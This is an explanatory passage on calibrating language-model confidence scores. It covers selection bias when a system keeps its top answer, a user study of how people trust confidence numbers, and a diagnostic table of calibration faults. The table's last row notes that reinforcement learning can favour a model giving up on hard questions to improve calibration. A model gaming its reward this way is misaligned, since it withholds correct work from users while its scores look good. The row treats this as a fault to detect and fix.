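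A predictor that is calibrated over all candidate answers can be overconfident about the ones a system selects. Suppose a model writes ten answers to every question. On 90 easy questions, all ten answers are right and get 90% confidence. On 100 hard questions, one wrong answer gets 90% and the other nine get less. Of the 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, 900 are right, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated at that level. But if the system keeps only the most confident answer to each question, it keeps 90 right answers and 100 wrong ones, all with 90% confidence, so only 47% of the answers it keeps are right.

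The remedy is to grade the answers the system selects and fit the correction to those. Changing the number of candidates changes the selection effect, so the correction then needs a new check. The same problem arises when developers compare many prompts or correction methods on one set of graded answers. The best performer's score will be somewhat too good, and developers can measure by how much only with graded answers they kept out of the comparison.

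### How people respond to the number

Kapoor and colleagues recruited 181 people, about 20 for each version of the study, to see whether confidence numbers affect decisions. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In most versions, participants also saw a language model's answer, often with a confidence number. The main comparison used Mistral 7B's answers with three kinds of confidence: P(True) without training, a trained predictor's output, and random numbers.

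With the trained predictor, people agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high and less often when it was low. They largely ignored the random numbers. Untrained P(True) was of little use to them because most of its values were close together. Some participants set their own thresholds. One became "very skeptical" below 50%, and another usually accepted anything above 45%. People who reason this way need calibrated confidence, because a good ranking alone isn't enough to choose a threshold.

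Better confidence numbers didn't clearly raise average accuracy, although Kapoor and colleagues report that the lowest-scoring participants benefited most. The finding about random numbers may not hold outside the study, because participants learned after every question whether they had been right and could soon discover that the numbers meant nothing. Most chatbot users get no such feedback and may well trust a bad number for much longer.

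### Finding the fault

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence is too high or too low, but right answers still rank above wrong ones | Overfitting, or a change in accuracy | Reliability diagram on fresh grades | Temperature, Platt or beta correction |
| Calibration is good overall but poor in some subjects | Errors that cancel | Separate diagram for each subject | More grades and a separate shift for each subject |
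| ECE is low, but nearly all answers get the same confidence | No useful signal | AUROC, and Brier score against a constant | A different signal, or an adapted predictor that reads the answer |
| Results are good in testing but poor in use | Distribution shift | At least 100 grades from actual use | A refitted correction, then broader training if the ranking is poor |
| Results get worse after a model update | Outdated grades or correction | Questions whose grades changed | New grades, a new correction and, if necessary, a new predictor |
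| Many confident "errors" turn out to be right | Grading mistakes | Hand check of confident errors | Better grading, then refitting |
| Stated confidence moves when the prompt is reworded | Sensitivity to wording | Several wordings for the same fixed answers | One fixed wording, with the threshold chosen for it |
| Selected answers are right less often than their confidence implies | Selection of overestimates | Grades for selected answers only | A correction fitted to selected answers |
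| Samples all agree on a wrong answer | Confident error | Comparison with a reliable source or a second model | An outside check before the answer is used |
| Calibration improves in reinforcement learning while accuracy on hard questions falls | A reward that favours giving up | Comparison with a copy trained only for correctness | A reward under which a right answer always earns more |
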